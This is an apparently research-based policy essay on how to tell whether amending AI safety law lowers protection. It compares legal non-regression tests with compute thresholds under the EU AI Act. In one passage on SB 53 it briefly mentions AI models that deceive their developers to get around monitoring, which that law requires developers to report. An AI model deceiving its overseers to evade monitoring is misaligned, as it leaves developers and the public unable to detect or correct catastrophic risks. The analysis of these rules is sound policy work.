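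The European Court of Justice's *Angelidaki & Ors* (2009) explains when a change breaches this clause. Fourteen people had worked on fixed-term contracts for two local authorities in Crete, and the authorities did not renew the contracts. A Greek law of 1920 had let courts treat a fixed-term contract as permanent if the work was not really temporary, even if it was the worker's first contract. A 2004 decree, which applied the directive to the public sector, removed this remedy except in some transitional cases and did not protect workers on a first or only contract. But the decree also limited public employers to three successive contracts and, in most cases, 24 months in total, and officials who broke these limits could go to prison.

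The Court set two conditions for a breach. The loss of protection must be connected with implementing the directive, which includes later amendments, so a government that cuts protection to pursue a separate aim does not breach the clause. The loss must also be large enough to affect the general level of protection under the country's law on fixed-term work as a whole.

On this test, leaving out public workers on a first contract did not count as a reduction in protection if they were a small share of all fixed-term workers in Greece. The new limits on successive contracts could offset the lost remedy, insofar as they were new to Greek law. The Court concluded that the decree did not appear to reduce protection and left the Greek court to check the facts. Greece still had to meet the directive's own minimum, whatever those facts were.

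This resembles a weighted score with no set weights. The Court did not explain how much prevention makes up for a lost remedy, so another court could weigh the same decree differently.

In an AI agreement, a clause with this wording would leave governments a lot of freedom to lower protection. The Court looked at the share of workers affected, which makes sense when each worker has roughly as much to lose. But a single exempt AI developer could account for most of the risk. A government could also argue that it had cut testing duties to help start-ups, and that the cut was unrelated to carrying out the agreement.

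### One pollution limit at a time

American water law tests for lowered protection by comparing individual limits. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage works needs a permit that limits what it discharges, and officials periodically renew that permit. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) explains the Act's "anti-backsliding" rule, under which a new permit generally may not contain a less strict limit than the old one.

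The Act's exceptions let officials relax some limits if, for example, the plant has changed substantially, new information has appeared, or events beyond the operator's control have left it with no reasonable remedy. Officials may also relax a limit if the operator installed the required equipment and ran it properly but still missed the limit. The new limit must still meet national discharge standards and the river's water quality standards.

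The exception for new information does not cover revised regulations, so a state cannot relax its own standard and then cite the relaxed standard as a reason to relax a permit. In one of the manual's examples, a sewage works tries to use this argument and fails.

In another example, a factory is limited to 60 milligrams of suspended solids per litre but discharges 100, and it asks officials to raise the limit to 100. New modelling shows that the river would meet its standards at 75. Officials may raise the limit to 75 but no further, so how far they can lower protection depends on the evidence.

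Comparing limits one by one can miss the loss of a broader duty. Oregon's environmental regulator renewed a discharge permit but removed an open-ended duty concerning the condition of the receiving water. NWEA, an environmental group, argued that this weakened the permit. The state's Court of Appeals disagreed, according to JD Supra's *Oregon Court of Appeals Confirms Removal of Receiving Water Limits*. The permit still had enforceable limits at the point of discharge, and the deleted duty was not a discharge limit. A court taking the same approach to New York's RAISE Act might overlook the loss of its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, because that ban was a broad duty about outcomes.

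### When a stricter standard brings weaker controls

The Clean Air Act has a stricter rule. EPA sets national air quality standards, and areas that miss the ozone standard must apply controls, which are stricter where the air is worse. If EPA relaxes a standard, section 172(e) of the Act requires every area that had not yet met the old standard to have controls "not less stringent than the controls applicable" before the change.

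In 1997 EPA tightened its ozone standard and changed how it measured ozone. The old standard was 0.12 parts per million, averaged over one hour, and the new one was 0.08, averaged over eight. These figures are not directly comparable, but EPA had said that an eight-hour standard of 0.09 would roughly continue the old level of protection. Only the drop from 0.09 to 0.08 therefore made the standard stricter, and the rest of the change from 0.12 came from the new method of measurement.

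The D.C. Circuit (2006), a federal appeals court in Washington, distinguished between "the measuring stick and the target". EPA had placed some areas with readings above 0.09 under a more flexible set of rules. The court held this unlawful because the air in those areas was at least as bad as the air for which Congress had prescribed detailed controls, and a new way of measuring it did not justify dropping those controls.

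The new standard could also have lightened duties in places such as Baton Rouge, Louisiana. The area still exceeded the old standard by 0.002 parts per million at its 1999 deadline and moved into the "Severe" class. Under the new standard it was "Marginal", and a local chamber of commerce argued that the area now had only the duties of that class.

Section 172(e) mentions only relaxed standards, and EPA had tightened the standard at issue. The court still accepted EPA's view that because areas must keep their controls when a standard is relaxed, they should also keep them when it is tightened. When the D.C. Circuit denied requests to rehear the case in *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), it explained that EPA could otherwise keep strengthening the standard "by the smallest margin" and never apply the controls that had delayed start dates.

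The EPA itself had wanted to drop some controls, including a permit system for new and expanded plants. It argued that the permits merely limited growth and that nobody could calculate in advance how much pollution they would prevent. The court replied that anything designed to constrain ozone levels is a control. AI rules would need a similarly broad definition of a control, because nobody can calculate how much risk an audit removes either.

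EPA also argued that it could drop the penalties for areas that missed their deadlines because no penalties were due until 2005, after its new rule came out. The court held that the penalties already applied, because Congress had meant them to influence behaviour before they fell due. By that reasoning, the EU's postponement of its high-risk AI duties would count as backsliding, even though the duties had not yet begun.

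A rule this strict can preserve controls that nobody needs. The D.C. Circuit read the Act as barring EPA from releasing states from requirements even if these had "proved too stringent and unnecessary to protect public health". This problem would probably be worse in AI, where a safety test can go out of date within a year or two, and developers would have to keep running it alongside its replacement. The Act partly remedies the problem by letting an area that meets the standard move controls into a contingency plan, from which they return automatically if the air gets worse. An AI law could likewise suspend an outdated test and restore it if, say, incidents of the relevant kind rose above a set number.

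### Ratchets and effects on trade

Trade agreements on services often use a ratchet clause to prevent countries from becoming less open to foreign suppliers. Each country lists its existing laws that break the agreement's rules, such as a cap on foreign ownership, and may keep them. It may also amend a listed law, as long as the law conforms to the agreement at least as much as it did immediately before the amendment. The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 had such a clause.

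Suppose a trade agreement has a ratchet clause, and a country lists under it a law that caps foreign ownership of telephone companies at 25%. If the country later raises the cap to 49%, it cannot lower it to 40%, even though 40% is still more open than the original 25%. It also cannot defend the lower cap by opening its banking sector, because the clause compares each law only with its previous version. The clause itself allows no justification for a stricter law, though trade agreements usually have general exceptions, such as one for national security.

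A services ratchet protects market access, so it would rarely cover a safety duty that treats domestic and foreign developers the same. The ratchet could matter if a government let only domestic firms audit AI models. An AI agreement could use the same structure for safety by barring amendments that make a testing duty less strict than it was just before the change.

Many labour clauses in trade agreements forbid lowering protection only when this affects trade. The EU–UK trade agreement's chapter on *Labour and Social Standards* defines the level of protection as what a party's law and standards provide "overall" in each of five areas, such as health and safety or fair working conditions. Neither side may reduce protection "in a manner affecting trade or investment" below its level at the end of the Brexit transition period on 31 December 2020. Under this wording, better safety rules could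 perhaps make up for worse ones within health and safety, but not for weaker rights to information at work, which fall in a separate area. Failing to enforce the law also counts as reducing protection, although each side keeps reasonable discretion over how it uses its inspectors.

The trade condition can be very hard to meet, as the CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel's *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017) shows. The United States complained under its trade agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic that Guatemala was not enforcing court orders in favour of workers. The agreement prohibited a sustained or recurring failure to enforce labour law "in a manner affecting trade". To apply this test, the panel asked whether the employer exported goods or competed with imports, what effects the failure had, and whether they were enough to give the employer some competitive advantage.

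The United States lost. Several garment makers had avoided paying workers what they owed, but without evidence of the total amount, the panel could not tell whether the savings gave them a competitive advantage. For shipping companies, the United States would also have had to show that the companies passed their savings on to exporters. The panel found a competitive advantage at only one garment maker, where workers had lost the chance to organise, and one company was not enough to show a recurring failure.

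A trade condition fits AI safety poorly. If a government stopped requiring tests of models that a developer uses only internally, the danger to other countries could rise even if nobody could show a commercial advantage. A better test for an AI agreement would be whether the change affects safety outside the country.

### Who has to prove that a loss was justified

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors a 1966 treaty on rights such as housing, health and social security, lets states take backward steps but makes them prove that each was justified. Under its General Comment No. 3 (1990), any deliberate backward step requires the most careful consideration, and the state must justify it by reference to all the rights in the treaty and show that it made full use of its available resources.

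General Comment No. 19 (2008), on social security, goes further by presuming that measures that lower protection are prohibited and requiring the state to prove that it carefully considered all the alternatives. The committee also asks whether the people affected genuinely took part in the decision, whether the measure discriminates, whether the harm will last, whether anyone has fallen below an essential minimum of social security, and whether an independent national body reviewed the decision.

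In *Ben Djazia and Bellili v. Spain* (2017), a couple with two small children complained to the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights about their eviction from a rented flat in Madrid. They had repeatedly applied for public housing without success, and the regional government had sold public housing to investors during the economic crisis. The committee found that Spain had not convincingly explained why it needed to reduce the stock when demand was rising, and that it had violated the family's right to housing. The committee's findings don't bind states the way a court judgment does.

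The burden of proof can decide a case when evidence is scarce. The United States had the burden in the dispute with Guatemala and lost largely because it lacked figures on what employers had saved. An outsider who complained about an AI policy would have the same problem, because the government and the developers hold most of the relevant information, such as the number of qualified testers and the results of past tests. If a government postpones a testing duty on the grounds that nobody is ready to do the tests, it can prove that claim much more easily than a critic can disprove it.

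This requirement could discourage sensible amendments, since a government would have to defend each one. It can be limited to material losses, and much of the evidence should already exist if the government had good reasons for the change. A bigger problem is that capable government lawyers can probably write a plausible justification for almost anything. A closed list of acceptable reasons, like the one in the Clean Water Act, would help.

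### The comparison test in California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) includes a test for comparing a federal rule with a state one, though not a new rule with an old one. It lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's rules on reporting critical safety incidents. The federal requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and their purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

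A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document. The developer complies with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones, and it violates SB 53 if it fails to meet the federal ones. Federal guidance that is voluntary everywhere else would therefore be binding in California on a developer that chose to follow it.

The clause covers only one subject and has no exception for a federal rule that is weaker for a good reason. The office must revoke the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions. It would therefore have to compare the rules again if the federal government relaxed its rule or California tightened its own.

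The word "substantially" allows a federal rule to differ somewhat from California's, but the law doesn't say by how much. A federal deadline of 16 days would probably be close enough to California's 15, and one of 60 days would not.

Comparison is harder when a new rule is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Suppose a federal rule required developers to report within 72 hours, but only when someone had died. It would be stricter than SB 53 on timing but weaker on coverage, because SB 53 also requires reports of some injuries, and of models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law does not specify whether the office should compare each feature or the reporting rules as a whole. Comparing each feature seems the safer reading, since a faster report of a death does not replace a warning about a deceptive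 model.

The federal rule could also pass the test without requiring reports to California, even if the state's emergency office then had less information about incidents than before.

### One amendment under seven tests

Suppose a country's AI law requires an independent test of every frontier model before release and a report of any serious incident within 15 days. While carrying out an international AI agreement, the government amends the law to exempt developers with annual revenue below $500 million from the test. These developers train about a tenth of the country's frontier models. In return, the amended law requires every developer to have a yearly outside audit and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The government says there are too few qualified testers.

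Under the dominance rule, the new law is not comparable with the old one. The legal tests give several different answers when adapted to AI safety.

| Test | What it compares | Can a government justify a loss? | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU labour directives | Overall level | Only a loss with a separate aim escapes | No reduction, if the exempt developers matter little or the audits make up for the loss |
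| Clean Water Act | Each limit | Yes, for listed reasons and above a minimum | Weaker, unless the shortage left no reasonable alternative |
| Clean Air Act | Each control | No | Weaker |
| Services ratchet | Each law with its previous version | Not under the ratchet itself | Weaker, because the testing duty is laxer than before |
| EU–UK labour clause | Overall level in each area | No, but the loss must affect trade | Probably no breach |
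| UN committee | Each backward step, in the light of all the rights | Yes, and the state has the burden of proof | Weaker, and unjustified unless the government proves its case |
| SB 53 | Incident reporting only | No | Stricter |

Small changes to the facts would alter some of these verdicts. If the exempt developers trained half of the country's frontier models, the policy would probably count as a reduction in protection under the EU labour test, unless the audits made up for it. If the government dropped the audits and the shorter deadline, the Clean Air Act verdict would stay the same, because gains elsewhere don't count under that test. It would also still be "weaker" if the independent tests had not been due to start until the following year, because a duty can apply before anyone can enforce it.

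The SB 53 test gives the most favourable result because it leaves out testing. The omission is reasonable in a clause meant to save developers from filing the same report twice, but it makes the clause a poor model for judging a whole policy. An AI agreement that borrowed the wording would have to extend the comparison to testing and enforcement.

The overall tests suit ordinary amendments better than the strict tests do, because these amendments often trade one provision for another. An agreement could therefore use an overall test for most of a policy and compare only a few core duties one by one.

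For those core duties, a sensible test would combine the Clean Water Act's short list of acceptable reasons and fixed minimum with the UN committee's burden of proof. In the invented case, the government would have to show how many testers there were, how many models needed testing, and why small developers could not wait their turn. If the testers could handle all but three models each year, the shortage would justify at most three exemptions a year, and the government would have to end them once it had enough testers.

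## What a compute threshold is for and which way it should move

Most of these tests work only if reviewers know which direction is stricter, which is easy to tell for a deadline but harder for a compute threshold. When a government raises its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the rule immediately covers fewer models, and a court comparing single provisions would probably call it weaker. But an unchanged threshold also covers different models from year to year. Whether a government should raise, lower or keep the threshold depends on what it is for.

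### Four purposes for one number

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* ties the choice of number to which models lawmakers want to reach and what compliance costs. Their purpose is usually one of these:

1. to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon
2. to cover only the most advanced models of the day
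3. to keep the number of regulated models small enough for the regulator to handle
4. to cover the models that are still dangerous after society has improved its defences

A single threshold can serve all four purposes for a while. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) named four models that had reportedly or probably passed 10^25 FLOP by July 2024, and thought there might be a handful more. Those models were among the most capable in the world, so any dangerous models were probably among them, and a small office could have examined each one. A few years later, the same threshold may serve one purpose but work against another.

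### How a fixed threshold loosens by itself

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Let c be a model's training compute and a(t) the efficiency gain after t years, with a(0) = 1. The model's effective compute is then

e = a(t)c

Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer would have needed in the reference year to train an equally capable model. If efficiency triples in a year, a model that takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train at the end of that year has an effective compute of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

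A law with a fixed threshold T covers a model if c is greater than T. Multiplying both sides by a(t) gives e > a(t)T, so the law covers only models whose effective compute is above a(t)T. That level rises whenever efficiency rises, even if nobody amends the law. To hold it at the original level, T0, the regulator needs a(t)T(t) = T0, or

T(t) = T0/a(t)

The table starts from 10^25 FLOP. It assumes that efficiency triples every year and that the largest training runs grow fourfold every year.

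| Years | Efficiency gain a(t) | Effective compute a model needs to fall under a fixed threshold | Threshold that holds capability constant | Threshold that follows the largest runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 27 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

After three years under the fixed threshold, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP without being covered by the law. That model's effective compute would be about 24 times the level the law originally covered.

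The last two columns move in opposite directions. The gap between them grows 12-fold each year (3 × 4), so by the third year the threshold that follows the largest runs is about 1,700 times as high as the one that holds capability constant (12^3 = 1,728). Two governments could start with the same threshold, end up that far apart, and both truthfully claim to have kept it up to date.

The fixed threshold lies between them. It becomes looser because increasingly capable models fall below it, but it also covers more models each year as training runs grow. So one side in a dispute can complain that an unchanged threshold has become too weak while the other complains that it has become too broad.

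### How fast efficiency rises

To estimate a(t), researchers choose a level of performance, find models from different years that reach it, and compare how much compute each took to train. If one model reached a given test score with 10^25 FLOP and another reached it a year later with 2 × 10^24, efficiency rose fivefold.

The published estimates are far apart. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites a range from 3 to 60 times a year. The older figure of a doubling every nine months works out at about 2.5 times a year, just below that range. Small differences in the yearly rate have large effects after three years:

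| Yearly efficiency gain | Threshold that holds capability constant after three years |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 10^22 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^19 |

A single Nvidia A100, a chip introduced in 2020, could perform 4.6 × 10^19 operations in under two days at full speed, and no regulator could supervise everyone who owns one.

Part of the spread comes from the choice of performance measure. Heim and Koessler point out that researchers have not agreed on a measure or on the stage of a model's life cycle at which to apply it. The timing matters because improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Researchers who test finished products will therefore tend to find faster progress than those who test models straight after pre-training.

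Companies have begun to publish some of the relevant data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve of Anthropic's pre-training loss (prediction error) over time, released a month after OpenAI's. An estimate based on pre-training loss would leave out gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve science problems or write code. Outsiders would also need to know how much compute each model took, which the companies usually keep secret.

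Even a perfect estimate would be an average, because efficiency differs between developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do. Suppose one developer is twice as efficient as another and the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The first could train a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and be exempt, while the second would need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train an equally capable model, which would fall under the rules. A regulator who wants to cover every model of that capability has to base a(t) on the most efficient developer.

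Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented figures where a new model design saves almost no compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A gain measured on the largest runs therefore overstates how much compute a small developer saves, and a regulator who divides the threshold by that gain will set it somewhat too low.

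A regulator also can't safely assume that efficiency will keep improving at the same rate. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own criterion for dramatic acceleration. The criterion is met when AI's contribution to research makes overall progress in capabilities twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. If the pace of efficiency gains alone doubled, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the constant-capability threshold after three years would be 1.4 × 10^22. A law that divided its threshold by three every year would have reached only 3.7 × 10^23 by then, about 27 times too high.

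Regulators could reset the threshold when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best model needed, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests.

### Why falling prices are a different measure

CNAS, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. This estimate combines better algorithms with cheaper hardware, so it is not an estimate of a(t). Cheaper hardware lets more companies afford 10^25 operations but doesn't change what a developer can achieve with them. If algorithms account for a threefold yearly gain and hardware for the rest, a regulator who used four instead of three would set the threshold after three years at 1.6 × 10^23, less than half the right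 figure.

Prices for using a model are an even less direct measure of training efficiency, because they depend on the cost of running the model, on competition, and on how much profit the company wants. A company can use extra compute to train a small model for longer so that it will be cheap to run. The price per answer then falls while the training compute rises, and a regulator who followed prices would wrongly conclude that training had become more efficient.

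### Covering a fixed level of capability

Holding capability constant makes sense because a dangerous model does not become safer when somebody releases a better one. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is just as useful to that person three years later, when it is far from the frontier. Barnett applies this reasoning to an international ban on the largest training runs, arguing that governments have to lower the threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it.

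Anthropic (2026) has moved in the same direction. When it supported California's SB 53, it called the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic has some interest in how its rivals are regulated, but this proposal would probably burden Anthropic more than most of them, as McCandlish acknowledged.

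A threshold with this purpose keeps falling until it covers people whom nobody meant to regulate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and over 200 by the time of writing. A threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would cover a training run that 2,000 A100 chips could finish in about a week at full speed. Barnett expects that continued progress would eventually make regulation by compute infeasible, for example if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

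Anthropic proposes combining the threshold with a test of company size. The duties would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would spare universities and start-ups, but it would also exempt small companies however capable their models are, and efficiency gains make it more likely that a small company will build a dangerous model.

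These are good reasons to stop lowering a threshold at some point, or to use something other than compute, but not to raise it. In the formula T(t) = T0/a(t), a rise in efficiency lowers the threshold, so better algorithms alone never justify raising a threshold meant to cover a fixed level of capability.

This conclusion does not depend on how fast efficiency rises, which is disputed. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute as a legal measure because it is hard to define and verify. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* raises similar doubts about writing a threshold in, say, "2023-level" effective compute, which would adjust for efficiency much as economists adjust prices for inflation. But to judge only the direction of a change, a reviewer just needs to know that a(t) is above 1, as it is under every estimate between 2.5 and 60 times a year.

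Heim and Koessler say that efficiency gains can be an argument for raising the threshold, because more small developers will reach a given capability and regulating them all is expensive. This concern about workload applies mainly when the regulator is already lowering the threshold to follow capability. Better algorithms don't make 10^25 operations cheaper, so by themselves they bring few new developers above a fixed threshold.

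A regulator can also discover that the original level was wrong. Heim and Koessler expect a threshold that governments set as a precaution to rise as evidence shows which models are harmless. Suppose tests show that the danger begins at 5 × 10^25 in the reference year's terms, five times the level the regulator assumed. That justifies raising T0 fivefold, but with threefold yearly gains the correct threshold would fall back to the original 10^25 within about 18 months. After three years it would be 1.9 × 10^24, so the correction would no longer justify a threshold above the original.

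### Covering only the most advanced models

A government may instead want to examine models that go beyond the current frontier. These models may have abilities that nobody has seen and that their developers failed to predict, so early scrutiny is most valuable for them. Their developers are also few in number and wealthy. The AI Act partly reflects this purpose where it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

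A threshold for this purpose has to rise as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler describe a version that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. This would also give the regulator a steady workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 14 to 16 new models covered each year from 2025 to 2028 under a rule like this.

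The drawback of raising the threshold is that models drop out of the rules while they are still dangerous. In the worked example, the year-three threshold of 6.4 × 10^26 corresponds to an effective compute of 1.7 × 10^28, which is 1,728 times the original level. A developer could train a model far more capable than any the law covered at the start and have no obligations to the regulator. This is acceptable only if society has by then learned to cope with such models. Without evidence that it has, the number of even more capable models in existence doesn't justify the exemption.

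A threshold that follows the largest training runs may also miss the most advanced models. If somebody trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a threshold set ten times lower, at 2 × 10^26, would not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A government that wanted to cover the best models would then cover the wrong ones, because it assumed that the largest runs produce the best models.

The assumption of fourfold growth is uncertain. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives four- to fivefold for pre-training. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Three years of fourfold growth from there would bring the largest runs to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, more than ten times what most of that year's Claude models used.

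That gap does not prove that growth has slowed. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post about the disclosure, notes that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the largest ones may have used more. Other companies may need more compute for the same result. The total also depends on what regulators count, such as compute for training models to reason, which Epoch AI found had grown tenfold every three to five months, though from a small base.

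If the largest runs grew only twofold a year, the frontier threshold after three years would be 8 × 10^25, or 216 times the constant-capability threshold. If they stopped growing, it would stay at 10^25, 27 times the constant-capability threshold. The two thresholds would be equal only if the largest runs shrank by two-thirds every year.

### Keeping the number manageable

Safety reports protect nobody if the regulator has too few staff to read them. This is a practical concern in the EU, where the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in August 2026. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. At the median, and with no more staff, the unit would have between four and five models per person.

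Kumar and Manning made the forecast by projecting how much compute developers would use for training and dividing it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. They then counted the models above each threshold and tested the method on past data. The range is a 90% interval. They also found that each year would add more models above a fixed threshold than the year before.

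The forecast may turn out too high. Methods like this depend on outside estimates of how much compute past models took, and McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's. Also, if better algorithms let developers reach their goals with smaller runs, fewer models will cross 10^25 than the historical pattern suggests. Models trained in smaller runs would be no safer as a result, and the regulator would have less work partly because the threshold had stopped covering capable models.

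Raising the threshold is a rather blunt way to reduce the workload. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, so a tenfold increase to that level would only about halve the count. It would also exempt some models as capable as those still covered, because developers differ in efficiency.

A manageable number depends on the regulator's budget, which the government controls. A government could cut the regulator's staff by half, declare the workload unmanageable, and raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler accept that lower regulatory burdens might be an argument for a higher threshold, but add that a regulator who raises it for this reason accepts more risk. Reviewers should therefore treat such a change as a loss of protection, though possibly a justified one. They should also ask whether the government could have hired more people, or required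 only a short notification from most developers and long reports from a few.

### Covering the risk that defences leave

The most serious argument for raising a capability-based threshold is that the same capability can become less dangerous. Companies can use AI to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers exploit them, so a model that could break into many networks in 2026 might get into few of them in 2029. Heim and Koessler list other factors, including how many malicious people want to use AI and how well institutions respond to attacks. They conclude that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall.

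This argument fits into the formula. Let d(t) be the factor by which better defences have raised the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, with d(0) = 1. The threshold that keeps risk constant is then

T(t) = T0 × d(t)/a(t)

Better defences are a reason to raise the threshold and more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, so it should rise only if defences improve faster. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a(t) is 27 after three years. Keeping the threshold at 10^25 is then justified if defences have raised the danger level 27-fold, and raising it to 10^26 only if they have raised it 270-fold. A government that can show only that defences have improved can justify lowering its threshold more slowly.

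The formula also shows when Heim and Koessler's upper limit fails. If more criminals start using AI, or if hospitals and water companies come to depend on software they cannot protect, d(t) drops below 1. The threshold then has to fall faster than efficiency gains alone would require.

Defences also improve unevenly. Suppose that after three years they have raised the danger level 100-fold for hacking but only twofold for biological weapons. The right threshold would then be 3.7 × 10^25 for hacking and 7.4 × 10^23 for biology. A general-purpose model can help with both, so a single threshold has to follow the lower figure, and better defences against hacking do not justify raising it. Specialised models can have separate thresholds, as biology models did in Biden's executive order.

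Nobody has a good measure of d(t), which makes the argument easy to abuse. A government could gather some evidence by keeping an old model and using it every year to attack a fresh sample of company networks, with the companies' permission. If the model broke into 40% of them the first year and 4% the next, defences against that model would have improved. Testers could then try stronger models until one reached 40% again, and compare its effective compute with the old model's. This test would work only for hacking. For pandemics, a government would have to rely on things like vaccine stocks and the speed of its laboratories, and on expert judgement of how much they help.

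Some of the improvement may also depend on the rule that the government wants to relax. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that responsible development at the frontier may give people time to prepare defences before dangerous abilities spread. The reports and tests that the threshold requires can warn them. Suppose hospitals have been repairing their software in time because a regulator told them what new models could do. If the government raises the threshold because of those timely repairs, hospitals may be less prepared for the next generation of models.

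### Using more than one threshold

Many governments want several of these things at once, and a single threshold can't achieve them all for long. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals with several thresholds that carry different duties. A low threshold could require developers to notify the regulator and run a standard set of tests, and a higher one could require outside evaluation before release. In the worked example, the regulator would lower the low threshold from 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^23 over three years to keep capability constant, and raise the higher one to 6.4 × 10^26 to follow the largest runs.

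The low threshold would cover many developers, so its duties would have to be easy to meet. The arrangement would also leave many capable models with only notification and standard tests as safeguards. But if the regulator ran short of staff, the government could raise only the higher threshold, and reviewers could see exactly which models had lost which protection.

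## Whether raising a threshold is recalibration or regression in practice

The EU has a single compute threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models, and since early 2025 governments, companies and experts have pressed the European Commission to revise it. Most want to raise it and call the change an update. Raising the threshold would be a recalibration if the new number served the rule's purpose at least as well as the old one did, and a regression otherwise.

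### An order to update that gives no direction

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 51* applies the strict rules to a general-purpose model if suitable tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the compute threshold, has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

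Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", and gives two reasons for a change, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Recital 111, the part of the preamble that explains the rule, calls 10^25 an initial threshold and gives the same two reasons for adjusting it. Neither passage specifies whether the threshold should go up or down.

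Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only a few models.

Of the four purposes a threshold can have, the recital mostly supports covering the most advanced models of the day, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of such models. The European Commission reads the Act this way too. Its published answers to common questions describe an update as a way to ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". The Commission adds that it could change the number, introduce additional thresholds, or both.

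But even this purpose doesn't settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. It has to rise if the most advanced models need larger training runs every year, and fall if developers reach the frontier with smaller ones. The recital also attributes systemic risk to "particularly high capabilities", and a reviewer who gives more weight to that phrase will want the threshold to fall as the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls.

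### Who wants a higher number, and why

France was the first to ask the Commission to update the threshold. In a document dated 20 January 2025, the French government urged it to do so by 2 August 2025, when the Act's duties for model developers began to apply, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). The document also asked for a pause in new legislation and more support for European AI start-ups. By that summer, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

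A lighter burden is a benefit, but it does not show that the rule would still serve its purpose. The better version of the French and German argument is about fairness. A European start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, two years behind the best American models, would have to carry out duties that lawmakers designed for the world's most advanced models.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, recommends raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before August 2025. It argues that the current threshold is too blunt and covers less capable models than the lawmakers intended. It also warns that any compute threshold risks overlooking "substantial performance gains that can be achieved with relatively less compute". The warning is sound, but it counts against the recommendation,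 because a higher threshold would overlook more of those gains.

The most credible call for a change came from independent experts. The EU's code of practice is voluntary and shows developers how to comply with the AI Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) reports that Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the group that drafted the code's safety chapter, with six vice-chairs. They all published a statement alongside the final code in July 2025, and that statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

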